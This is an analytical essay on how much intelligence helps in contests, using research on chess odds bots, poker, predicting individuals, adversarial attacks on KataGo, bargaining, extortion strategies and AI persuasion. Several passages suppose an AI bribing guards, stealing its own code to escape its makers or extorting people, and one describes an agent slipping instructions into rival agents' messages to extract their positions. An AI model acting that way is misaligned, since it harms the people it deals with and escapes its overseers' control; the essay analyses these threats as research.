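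Even perfect play guarantees a player only the value of the game, which may be a bad result for that player. In the board game Hex, two players take turns placing stones, each trying to connect a different pair of opposite sides, and a draw is impossible. Ismail notes that the first player has a winning strategy, though nobody has worked out what it is on large boards. If the second player had one, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then win by following that strategy, because an extra stone never hurts. So the second player loses every game against a perfect first player, however clever or unpredictable the second player is. Hex players can make a match fair by taking turns to go first, but two sides in a war can't swap positions halfway through.

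## What is information about the opponent worth, and how much of it is there?

A chess player who starts without a queen has to rely on the opponent's mistakes, so odds chess is a good test of what an opponent model is worth. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) compared two ways for Leela Chess Zero to look ahead at queen odds. One assumes the opponent will find the best replies, and the other assumes the opponent will keep making mistakes.

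### How more thought can make a player worse

Leela looks ahead by building a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. Each time, it starts from the position on the board and works down the tree until it reaches a position it has not examined. At every step it follows the move *a* with the highest value of

*Q*(*a*) + *c* × *P*(*a*) × √*N* / (1 + *N*(*a*)).

Here *Q*(*a*) is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through move *a*, and *P*(*a*) is the probability that Leela's neural network gives the move before any search. *N* is the number of times the search has visited the current position, *N*(*a*) is the number of those visits that tried move *a*, and *c* is a constant. Early on, the second term matters most, so the search favors moves the network rated as probable. Later, *Q* matters most, and nearly all the visits go to the move with the highest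 average evaluation.

The ordinary search uses the same rule for the opponent's turns, with the evaluations seen from the opponent's side. The longer the search runs, the better the opponent's predicted replies become.

An invented example shows why this hurts a player who is a queen down. Suppose Leela can make a quiet move that wins 20% of the time, or set a trap that wins 70% of the time if the opponent takes the bait and 5% otherwise. A short search gives the bait 60% of its visits, so it values the trap at 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 5% = 44%, and Leela sets the trap. A longer search finds that taking the bait is a mistake and moves its visits to the correct reply. The trap's value then falls towards 5%, and Leela plays the quiet move, even if most humans would have taken the bait.

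Search-contempt changes the search only on the opponent's turns. It uses the ordinary rule until it has visited a position a set number of times. It then freezes each reply's share of the visits and chooses all later replies at random in those proportions. In the example, it would keep choosing the bait 60% of the time and use the extra computation to find better moves for Leela.

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
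|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With the ordinary search, Leela played worse at 20,000 positions than at 800. The other column shows that this was because of a false assumption about the opponent. From the ordinary-search column alone, we might have concluded that more thinking has negative returns in queen-odds chess.

The opponent model also became more valuable as Leela searched more. If we treat the percentages as scores and apply the Elo formula, search-contempt was worth about 110 rating points at 100 positions, 160 at 800 and 450 at 20,000. Search-contempt's own gains from more computation hardly flattened. It gained about 165 points per tenfold increase between 100 and 800 positions, and 147 between 800 and 20,000.

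According to Joshi, the ordinary search played best when it examined about 800 positions at queen odds, 10,000 at rook odds and 20,000 at knight odds. The worse the starting position, the sooner the search should stop looking for the opponent's best replies.

The table comes from games against one fixed opponent, so the numbers could be quite different against another. Search-contempt assumes only that its opponent will respond badly to roughly the same moves as a very short search would, and it uses no information specific to that opponent. Even so, Joshi reports that the method added about 150 rating points to the Leela odds bots in online games against humans, enough to turn a 50% score into 70%.

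A wrong model of the opponent can lead to serious mistakes. In a game from the normal starting position, with the limit set at five visits, search-contempt pushed a pawn, reaching a position that the network rated as level. A deeper search rated it at −0.82, on a scale where −1 is a certain loss. An opponent who judged the position as the network did would not have punished the move, but a strong one would probably have won. The bots' developers later reduced this risk by using part of each search for ordinary look-ahead.

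### What an opponent model adds in poker

The poker program Libratus won by a large margin without modeling its opponents or trying to exploit their individual habits. In 2017 it played 120,000 hands against four top professionals and won an average of 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. (The big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that start each hand.) Libratus's developers used the professionals' bets mainly to find gaps in the program's strategy, which it repaired overnight.

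A rough calculation shows how much a player might gain from modeling one opponent. Suppose the player bluffs with a bet the size of the pot. The bluff breaks even if the opponent folds half the time. Against an opponent who folds 60% of the time, it earns a fifth of the pot on average. If the pot is ten big blinds and the chance to bluff comes once in 50 hands, the player gains four big blinds per 100 hands.

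The player needs about 190 of these bluffs to tell 60% from 50%, using the same test that took about 400 rounds to detect a bias towards rock. At one chance in 50 hands, that takes about 9,700 hands. Each professional played about 30,000 hands against Libratus over 20 days. At that pace, the player would need about six days of full-time poker to learn a habit worth roughly a quarter of what Libratus earned without it.

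This is only one habit, and a good player would study many at once and start to act on them before the evidence was strong. But poker also hides much of the evidence. When the opponent folds, the player doesn't see their cards and so can't tell whether the fold was a mistake.

A poker player who already knows that most people fold too often can bluff from the first hand. Knowledge of people in general saves much of the time it takes to learn about one person, and far more of it is available than knowledge of any individual.

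### How well can a machine predict people in general?

The information about human players used to train the Leela odds bots came mostly from game records and simulation. Kaufman explains in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that the developers used networks trained on human games to imitate human players. Leela played these networks while missing a piece, usually for 100,000 to 500,000 games, and the developers trained the odds networks on the results. Kaufman also tests new versions mainly against the imitations. The people in the original records were playing ordinary chess and had never faced a program that gave odds, but their games were enough to build a useful practice opponent.

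In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) tried something similar for many kinds of human choices. They collected the results of 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. They wrote the experiments out in ordinary language and used them to train Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict what each person would choose next. The trained model is also called Centaur.

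The researchers held out a tenth of the participants to test it. The table converts their measure of fit into the probability that each model typically assigned to a person's actual choice.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the training | Specialised psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar experiment with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
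| Three options, after training on similar tasks with two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, a new subject | 19% | 15% | none available |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments, and it still did better than them when the task changed. Its predictions of what people would do were still far from certain. It predicted each choice using the person's earlier choices in the same experiment, so part of its success came from information about that person.

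Psychologists disagree about whether a model like this explains the human mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a paper on interpreting such results, accepts that Centaur appears to predict some participants' decisions effectively. Prediction is enough for exploitation, since Ben can take advantage of Ann's preference for her right hand without knowing the reason for it.

A modest advantage over chance can be worth a lot if a player can use it many times. If Ben could guess Ann's hand 64% of the time, he would win 28 pence a round on average. But most of Centaur's data comes from people who had little at stake and no reason to hide their next move, which is rarely true of an opponent in a serious conflict.

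### How well can a machine predict one person?

Predicting how one person differs from others has proved much harder. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested how a language model simulates individuals. Each person first answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, abilities and economic preferences, which took nearly two and a half hours on average. The researchers gave the model all of a person's answers and asked it to respond as that person would. They then ran 19 new studies with the real people and compared their responses with the model's on 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a news article.

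The table shows the average error, converted to a scale from 1 to 7, and the correlation between the predictions and people's real answers. A correlation of 0 means the predictions did not track differences between people at all, and 1 means they tracked them perfectly.

| What the model knew about the person | Average error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.60 points | 0.08 |
| 14 facts such as age, income and party | 1.52 points | 0.15 |
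| Answers to more than 500 questions | 1.51 points | 0.20 |

Answers picked at random would be wrong by 2.23 points. Most of the improvement on that figure came from the language model's existing knowledge of people in general. The 14 facts helped slightly, and the hundreds of further answers reduced the error by only about a hundredth of a point. Those answers also improved the correlation, but a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only 4% of the variation between people.

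These are steep diminishing returns to information, at least for this method. We can't tell from the experiment whether the answers contained little more useful information or the model failed to use what was there. Peng and colleagues found that the copies were too rational and too close to stereotypes, which suggests that better models could get more out of the same answers.

People's own inconsistency limits how accurate such predictions can be. In an earlier test of copies built from the same 500 questions, people reproduced their own earlier answers with about 82% accuracy. The copies were 72% accurate, which is 88% of that figure. No amount of intelligence could raise accuracy above about 82% in that test using only what the person had said before, though new information about their mood or circumstances might help.

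Park and colleagues had more success with interviews of about two hours. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports their results as a share of how consistently each person answered when retested two weeks later. On a large survey of social attitudes, copies built from the interviews reached 83%, compared with 74% for copies that knew only demographic facts. In economic games, the closest of their tests to strategic interaction, the interview-based copies reached 66%. Peng and colleagues point out that the data are not public, so outsiders can't check how much the interviews covered the test questions.

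*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (November 2026) used language models to predict people's answers to personality questionnaires from their own writing. Most of the models' predictions stayed close to guesses about the average person. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, and only for some traits.

How much this matters depends on whether a plan needs a particular person. Suppose an AI wants to bribe 100 guards out of a million, and one guard in 10,000 would accept. If it can make the offer to all of them, it doesn't need to know anything about the individuals, although the 999,900 who refuse could report it. If it needs the one guard who holds a certain key, it can infer from the average only that the offer will almost certainly fail. A superintelligence would therefore have plenty of data for plans that can work through anyone, but much less for plans that depend on one person's decision.

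### When the weaker player has the better information

Information can also help the weaker side, and the best evidence comes from Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It could practise as much as was useful against a copy of KataGo that did not learn from the games. It also had a very good opponent model, because it could run KataGo's neural network on any position and used that network to predict KataGo's replies when looking ahead.

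Training the attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo set to play well above the best human level, yet it lost to human amateurs. It won by leading KataGo to build a ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before it lost the ring, often until one move before.

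More search reduced KataGo's losses only slowly. The attacker's 97% win rate was against a KataGo that searched 4,096 positions a move. The attacker still won 82% of 50 games when KataGo searched a million positions a move, and 72% when it searched ten million, which takes over an hour a move on good home hardware. The attacker itself did best when it searched between 128 and 600 positions. With more search, its results stayed level or got slightly worse.

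Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the method by studying the attacker's games. Pelrine then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without help from a computer, and won even after giving it nine handicap stones. In normal play, KataGo can probably give the best professionals at least two stones. By that rough measure, knowing about this one weakness was worth at least eleven stones to a human player, more than the difference in skill between KataGo and the world champion.

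Without further training, the attacking program won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. People who understood the idea behind its attack did much better, beating both programs and several others. So a player who understands why one opponent fails can use that knowledge against new opponents, and a superintelligence would presumably be good at this too.

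### Can the stronger side repair its weaknesses?

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions with rings of stones to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others by training a new attacker against each defended program.

| Defence | Best new attacker's wins | Positions the defender searched per move |
|---|---|---|
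| Training on positions with rings | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| A different type of neural network | 78% | 65,536 |

With the defences, KataGo stopped losing to the original attacker, and new attacks became harder to find. In the repeated rounds, finding each new attack took about 18 times as much computation as learning to beat it. All three defended programs still lost to variations on the ring that a human would handle easily. Another attacker instead got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason and then lose a group because of a rule against repeating positions. It won 91% of games against a KataGo that searched 512 positions a move, though it did worse when KataGo searched more.

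Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, reduced the problem by mixing two types of network, one suited to local patterns and the other to the whole board. On 24 recorded games, the chance that the ring attack would work fell from 70% to 24%. However, the games came from an attacker trained against a different program, and the defences that Tseng and colleagues tested also did well against old attacks.

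In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator, David Wu, says that the program now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that nobody knows how to make such a network reliable in all of them. There are too many combinations of ring size, surrounding groups and escape routes to train on every one. A person can usually pick up the principle from a few examples.

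These results show that a program can be far better than humans on average and still have a weakness that a human can exploit, but not that a superintelligence would have one as simple as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and suggest that training methods designed to approach an equilibrium, like those used in poker, may leave fewer weaknesses. KataGo also can't detect that it has just lost 50 games the same way, while a superintelligence probably would. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that change during play as the attacker learns.

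The attack also depended on having a copy of the opponent. The people who build an AI can test a copy of it in millions of invented situations, though the tests are informative only if the AI behaves the same way outside them. An AI can't copy a general and fight the same battle a million times. It might practise against a simulation, but the simulated people tested so far have been much less accurate than a copy of KataGo's network. If an AI stole its own code and kept changing, its makers would gradually lose their advantage.

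### When information runs out

In a one-off encounter, even a superintelligence has to rely on what it knows about people in general and any existing records of its opponent. If Ben plays a single round of the coin game against a stranger, he has no time to learn the stranger's habits. But if he knows that 60% of people hide the coin in their right hand, he can guess "right" and win 20 pence on average.

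In longer contests, the opponent may change before the information becomes useful. A player who waits 400 rounds to confirm that an opponent favours rock will gain nothing if the opponent picks a new habit every 200 rounds.

David Navara's 7–3 win against an early knight-odds bot shows how a person can deliberately adapt to an opponent. In the month before the match, the bot had scored about 92% against players with an average rating of 2,389, in blitz games that it started without its queen's knight. Sadler (2024) reports in *GM David Navara* that Navara played through more than 250 games by hand and worked out solid ways to develop the pieces. He also prepared a few simple rules, such as exchanging queens and keeping the position quiet, which avoided the complications the bot relied on. The bot had not prepared for Navara. However, he was also much stronger than its usual opponents, so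 preparation explains only part of the result.

An opponent can also plant false information. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player favours rock for 400 rounds at £1 each, and a clever opponent answers with paper every time. The player loses about £40. If the next round is for £1,000 and the opponent plays paper again, the player can choose scissors and win about 25 times what they lost. A wary opponent would expect this and return to the equilibrium mix for the £1,000 round, but then what it had learned about the player would not help it in that round.

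A capable agent can get some of the missing data by experiment, for example by making small offers or practising on similar people. This works very well for learning about people in general. The copies tested by Peng and colleagues missed the mean human answer by about a third of a standard deviation on average, which is roughly the error expected from averaging the answers of ten people chosen at random. An AI in contact with millions of people could ask far more than ten, and could learn in an afternoon things it could not work out from the old answers, however long it thought about them.

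Experiments on a single opponent are harder. Each one can reveal what the experimenter wants to know, and a suspicious opponent can respond deceptively. Small tests may also be poor evidence about large decisions. An AI could learn how a president bargains over minor matters, but it would have to send an ultimatum to learn how the president responds to one, and by then it would be too late to use the answer in planning.

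## Does the smarter side get the better deal in bargaining?

In bargaining, unlike chess, both sides can gain and either can refuse a deal. Suppose a seller would sell a piano for anything above £300 and a buyer would pay up to £500. At any price in between, both are better off than with no sale, and their gains add up to £200, which economists call the surplus. Even a superintelligent buyer could gain no more than £200 from this seller, as long as the seller knows their own limit and sticks to it.

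Within that range, every extra pound for one side is a pound less for the other. But neither side can guarantee itself a share of the surplus, because the other can always walk away and leave both with nothing. In a zero-sum game, by contrast, each side can guarantee itself at least the game's value through its own play.

### What it is worth to know the other side's limit

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a pie of size 1, and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, but real people often turn down small shares. Suppose each responder has a lowest acceptable share, and these minimums are spread evenly from 0 to 0.5.

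If a proposer offers a share *x* of up to 0.5, the responder accepts with probability 2*x*, and the proposer then keeps 1 − *x*. The proposer therefore earns 2*x*(1 − *x*) on average. An offer of 0.25 earns 0.375, an offer of 0.4 earns 0.48, and the best offer, 0.5, earns 0.5. A superintelligence that knew only the range of responders' limits could do no better.

A proposer who knows each responder's exact limit can offer just that and keep 0.75 on average. The extra 0.25 comes entirely from information. Partial information also increases the proposer's earnings. The table shows what a proposer earns by sorting responders into equal-sized groups, from least to most demanding, and offering each group its highest limit.

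| Number of groups | Average result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.688 |
| 8 | 0.719 |
| Exact limits known | 0.750 |

Each doubling adds half as much as the one before. A proposer who can only tell stubborn people from easy-going ones already gets half the possible gain, so a far better judge of character could add at most another 0.125.

If the proposer offers more to people who seem stubborn, responders also have a reason to seem stubborn and hide how little they would accept. *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* describes the same problem between states. A leader who knew how much an adversary would tolerate could demand exactly that much and avoid war, but leaders have reasons to exaggerate their resolve.

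### Patience

Most negotiations allow counteroffers. In a model that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two sides take turns to propose a split, and every round of delay makes the pie worth less to them. Suppose that a pie in the next round is worth a fraction *a* of its present value to Ann and a fraction *b* to Ben. Let *A* be the share Ann gets when she proposes, and *B* the share Ben gets when he proposes. Ann has to offer Ben only what waiting is worth to him, so *A* = 1 − *bB*. In the same way, *B* = 1 − *aA*. Together these give

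*A* = (1 − *b*) / (1 − *ab*).

If *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.4, Ann gets 94% of the pie when she proposes first and 84% when Ben does. Intelligence does not appear in the formula, so if Ben reasons correctly, a superintelligence in Ann's place gets the same share as anyone else with her patience. The superintelligence could also be the less patient side, for example if it expected its makers to replace it within a month.

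### When it helps not to understand

Intelligence can even be a handicap in bargaining, the economist Thomas Schelling argues in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). He imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. A seller who knows this would hold out for more. So the buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third person that the buyer won't pay more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost the buyer $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to them. The seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

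This tactic works only on a seller who understands the bet. In the ultimatum game, if a responder commits to refusing anything below 0.9, a proposer who knows this offers 0.9 and keeps 0.1. A proposer who doesn't know about the commitment still offers 0.5, the responder refuses, and both get nothing.

Schelling points out that a threat of mutual destruction can't deter someone who isn't intelligent enough to understand it, and that a sophisticated negotiator may struggle to seem as obstinate as someone who really is. Being unable to give way can also protect people. A time lock on a bank vault makes it pointless to threaten the staff, and a negotiator whose legislature won't meet for months can't make concessions that need its approval.

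Such arrangements could protect people from a superintelligence that needed their cooperation, but only if it knew about them before it committed itself to a threat. As Schelling notes, being out of town when the messenger arrives does no good if the other side is already bound to carry out the threat. The arrangements also wouldn't protect people from an AI that could get what it wanted without their cooperation, for example by opening the vault itself.

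A smarter side might also be better at making commitments and undoing its opponent's. Schelling's seller could defeat the bet by offering the third person a modest sum to cancel it. A negotiator can sometimes undo an opponent's commitment by showing that its terms are ambiguous. A superintelligence would probably find more of these openings than a person would. It could also commit itself to any offer by handing the negotiation to a simple program that can't change the offer and letting the other side inspect the code. A clever party can often copy the advantages of a stupid one, so I don't think Schelling's argument gives humans much lasting protection.

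Bargaining carries a risk that intelligence can't remove. If a buyer and seller negotiate by letter, each may sign a binding final demand before the other's arrives, and if the two demands conflict, there is no sale. Neither can prevent this by reasoning better, because the other's letter may already be in the post.

### Extortion without a threat

When two sides deal with each other repeatedly, one can put pressure on the other without announcing anything. The standard model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In one version, each earns 30 cents if both cooperate and 10 cents if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 50 cents and the cooperator nothing. Defecting always earns more in a single round, but players who meet again can reward and punish each other.

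In 2012 the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson proved that one player can fix the relation between the two players' long-run earnings, whatever the other does. A player with an extortionate strategy uses this to gain a multiple of what the other gains. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (2014), Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski tested such strategies on people, using the payoffs above.

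Their strongly extortionate program never cooperated after a round in which the human defected. It cooperated 69% of the time after both had cooperated, and 54% of the time after it had defected against a cooperating human. If the human always cooperates, the program cooperates in about 64% of rounds, so the human averages 19 cents a round and the program 37. If the human always defects, both get 10. The human therefore does best by cooperating every time, even though this gains the human only 9 cents a round over mutual defection and gains the program 27. However the human plays, the program's gain over mutual defection is three times the human's.

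The program needs to remember only the previous round, so playing this way takes very little intelligence. Yet researchers had studied the game for decades before anyone noticed such strategies. A superintelligence might find other simple strategies that people have overlooked.

Sixty biology students each played 60 rounds against one of four programs, without knowing that their opponent was a program. All four programs made cooperation the human's best response. Two were extortionate, and the other two were generous, meaning that they let the human earn at least as much as the program did.

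| Program | Cents per round if the human always cooperated | Cents per round in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 37 | 19.2 |
| Mild extortion | 33 | 20.8 |
| Mild generosity | 30 | 23.5 |
| Strong generosity | 30 | 23.7 |

The extortionate programs earned more than the people they played, but less than the generous programs did. People cooperated in 34% of rounds against extortionate programs and 68% against generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing extortionate programs refused to cooperate at all. Cooperating ten percentage points less often cost a person about 1.1 cents a round, but cost the strongly extortionate program 2.9 cents.

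People were willing to give up money for fairness, which limited what the programs could take, as in the ultimatum game. They may be less willing to do so when facing a machine. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) found that extortion earned more than generosity when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer.

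Resistance also works less well for people who are easy to replace. In the experiment in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players could replace a partner. Those who used this power to extort earned 27.1 cents a round, compared with 22.1 for those who had it but didn't extort. The extorters' partners earned 16.1 cents instead of 22.1.

### When AI agents bargain for people

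Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested what happens when one side has a better negotiator. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told its AI, Claude, what they wanted to buy and sell. Claude agents then traded the items without human involvement. The company ran four versions of the market at once. In two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

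For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was 12% or 13% of the average price, which was about $20. Opus also completed about two more deals per person than Haiku. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. They gave these answers after seeing the results of all four markets. Outside an experiment they would see only one, so a disadvantage would be even harder to spot.

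*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition led by MIT researchers, in which 278 people wrote instructions for AI agents. The agents then held 180,098 negotiations over furniture prices, rental contracts and jobs. Agents with warm, friendly instructions did better overall because they reached more deals, although on slightly worse terms. Dominant agents got better terms, but more of their negotiations broke down. In the ultimatum game, too, a proposer who demands more risks more refusals.

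One of the agents that claimed the most value tricked its opponents into revealing their bargaining positions by slipping instructions into its messages. It ranked in the bottom 12% for opponent satisfaction, though the opponents giving the ratings were also AI agents. The agent that earned the most points in the rental and job negotiations prepared thoroughly, hid its reasoning, and left its opponents among the most satisfied in the competition.

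AI agents also do well against people. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had business students negotiate with GPT-5 at the end of a negotiation course. They negotiated the price of a property in 89 sessions and a job offer in 55. GPT-5 did as well as the students or better, even though the students negotiating the job offer had just been taught how to trade concessions across several issues.

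### Does a wider gap bring a bigger share?

The total gain from a deal and each side's share of it have separate limits. In another exercise in *PieArena*, 23 pairs of students negotiated a job offer with several terms and captured 87% of the best possible joint gain. Two copies of GPT-5 captured 96%, and 97% with extra software that helped them plan and keep track of the other side's wishes. The same software raised the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash from 75% to 86%. A perfect pair would gain only about a seventh more than the students did, so a superintelligence could add little to the joint gain.

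Dividing the surplus leaves more room for skill. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), AI agents haggled over cars, electronics and houses. The table shows what weaker models lost against DeepSeek-R1, compared with the prices that two copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed on.

| Weaker model | Extra paid as buyer | Lost revenue as seller |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.1% | 6.9% |
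| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.1% | 14.1% |

The sellers' losses grew as the gap widened, while the buyers' losses levelled off at about 2%. One likely reason is that both sides knew the retail price. Two strong agents settled about 6% below it, so a buyer with no bargaining skill who paid the retail price would pay only about 6.5% more than a strong buyer. Nothing similar limited the sellers' losses until the price fell to their wholesale cost.

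The most detailed evidence comes from *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), which studied 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts. The buyer had private information about demand, and the results were compared with a game-theoretic equilibrium. The strongest models captured 98.9% of the available surplus and the weakest group 91.0%, before counting the cost of delay. When GPT-5.2 sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-mini got 35% of the surplus. When they swapped roles, GPT-5.2 got 52% as the buyer. The stronger model therefore did about 17 percentage points better than the weaker one in the same role.

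Other differences mattered as much or more. Qwen3-Max, the strongest Qwen model in the study, kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to the top models from OpenAI and Google. When GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini bargained with each other, the buyer got about 67% of the surplus when it was the more patient side and 26% when the seller was. That difference of about 40 percentage points is more than twice the effect of having the stronger model.

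When copies of the same model negotiated with each other, a much more patient seller took only about 60% of the surplus, compared with about 87% in equilibrium. A better negotiator might get much of that difference, unless the other side refused the split as unfair, as people often do.

Knowing more about the other side might not be enough to get a better deal. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reports that AI agents often work out early and accurately what the other side wants, but then fail to use this when trading concessions. *LLM Rationalis?* finds that better models don't negotiate better. However, the four models it compared with people were all small, such as GPT-4o-mini, so this finding is little evidence about wide gaps in ability.

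In a single deal, the smarter side's advantage probably grows with the gap at first, then levels off as the other side nears the point where it would rather walk away. This limit only protects people who can recognise a bad deal. In Liang and Xu's experiment, 19.2% of negotiations between the weakest models ended in a contract that lost money for one side, although the instructions forbade it. The strongest models never agreed to such a contract when they negotiated with copies of themselves. A side that makes this mistake can lose more than the deal's whole surplus, but a simple automatic profit check would prevent it.

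A clever bargainer can also raise the ceiling on its gains. If the piano seller's limit of £300 comes from a neighbour's offer, the buyer could first sell the neighbour a cheaper piano, or persuade the seller that the piano has woodworm. The seller might then accept £100.

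## How much more persuasive than people can an AI be?

Persuasion can remove a limit that depends on the other side's beliefs, such as the lowest price the piano seller will accept. But persuasion also has limits, and the clearest one comes from a model of a listener who reasons perfectly.

### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagine a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as often as possible. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt seems at least 50% likely. The prosecutor designs the investigation, for example by choosing which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but must report the full result honestly. The judge knows the design.

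If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is only 30% likely to be guilty and the judge needs at least 50% to convict. An investigation that always reveals the truth leads to 30 convictions. The prosecutor does best with a less precise investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, and clears the other 40. The judge knows that half of the 60 incriminated defendants are guilty, which is just enough to convict, and so convicts all 60.

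No other investigation can do better. The judge's estimates of guilt must average 30% over all cases, so evidence that raises the estimate in some cases must lower it in others. Suppose the judge convicts a share *p* of defendants and thinks guilt at least 50% likely in each of those cases. The average estimate over all cases is then at least 0.5*p*. Since that average is 0.3, *p* cannot exceed 0.6. This maximum is the listener's initial probability divided by the probability at which the listener acts. A superintelligent prosecutor would get 60 convictions, the same number as a human who had worked through the example.

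A more cautious judge lowers the ceiling on convictions. Robertson studies a judge who especially dislikes convicting innocent people. If a wrongful conviction is twice as bad for this judge as a correct verdict is good, the judge convicts only when guilt seems at least 75% likely, and the ceiling falls to 40%. A prosecutor who doesn't know this, and tries to make guilt seem only 50% likely, gets no convictions. A judge who demands 99% certainty convicts at most 30.3% of the time, hardly more than if the prosecutor always revealed the truth. Selecting evidence cleverly therefore helps least with listeners who insist on near certainty, as people may when the stakes are high.

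*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Stewart, 2025) shows that a prosecutor who gathers evidence in private and discloses only part of it can often do as well as one who must report everything, provided the judge can verify whatever the prosecutor discloses.

### Why real listeners are different

Real people may be easier to persuade than this judge, because they can forget that a speaker has selected the evidence. Suppose a test incriminates 60% of guilty people and 40% of innocent ones. A prosecutor runs 20 such tests on an innocent defendant, gets 8 incriminating results and shows the judge only those. A judge who believes no other tests were run will think guilt 92% likely, when the probability given all 20 results is only 8%. With enough tests, the prosecutor could get such a judge to convict nearly everyone, so the 60% ceiling would no longer apply.

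Other mistakes make people harder to persuade. They may distrust the speaker, ignore good evidence or defend a view because they have just argued for it. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) gave people a side to argue in short online debates. In three of the experiment's four versions, participants tended to become more attached to their assigned side. The formal model gives no upper limit on how far listeners like these can be persuaded, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

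### What makes a chatbot more persuasive?

In most of these experiments, people rate their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100. The effect of a message or conversation is the difference in average agreement between people who received it and people who did not.

In single messages, larger models are only slightly more persuasive. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested messages of about 200 words from 24 language models on nearly 26,000 American adults. A model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points. The best-fitting curve implied that a model ten times the assumed size of the best models at the time would move opinion less than 1 point more than those models, and one a hundred times the size only 1.25 points more.

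One likely reason is that a short message mainly has to be coherent, stay on the subject and argue for the right side. Small models often failed at this, while the best ones already had perfect scores.

Conversations leave more room for improvement. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models talk with nearly 77,000 people in Britain about 707 political issues. Talking with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points more than reading a message it had written. The table shows how much other changes added. Its starting points come from a later version of the paper.

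| Change | Effect before the change | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the training computation | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| A hundred times the training computation | 10.6 | 3.2 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| The same method, companies' own finished models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the listener | 8.5 | 0.4 |

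The first two rows are forecasts from the trend across models. Each tenfold increase in computation adds the same 1.6 points, so each further point takes far more computation than the last. How a model is trained matters more. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but trained differently by OpenAI, shifted people's views by 8.6 and 11.8 points.

The researchers trained a second model on about 56,000 conversations to predict how each reply would change the listener's mind. At every turn, the chatbot then wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, matching the weaker version of GPT-4o. An actor without a large data centre could therefore have a very persuasive chatbot.

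Most of the successful changes also led the models to make more factual claims. Across the different styles of argument, each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of what they tested would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who disagreed at the start. The AI would make about 22 claims per conversation, about 30% of them inaccurate.

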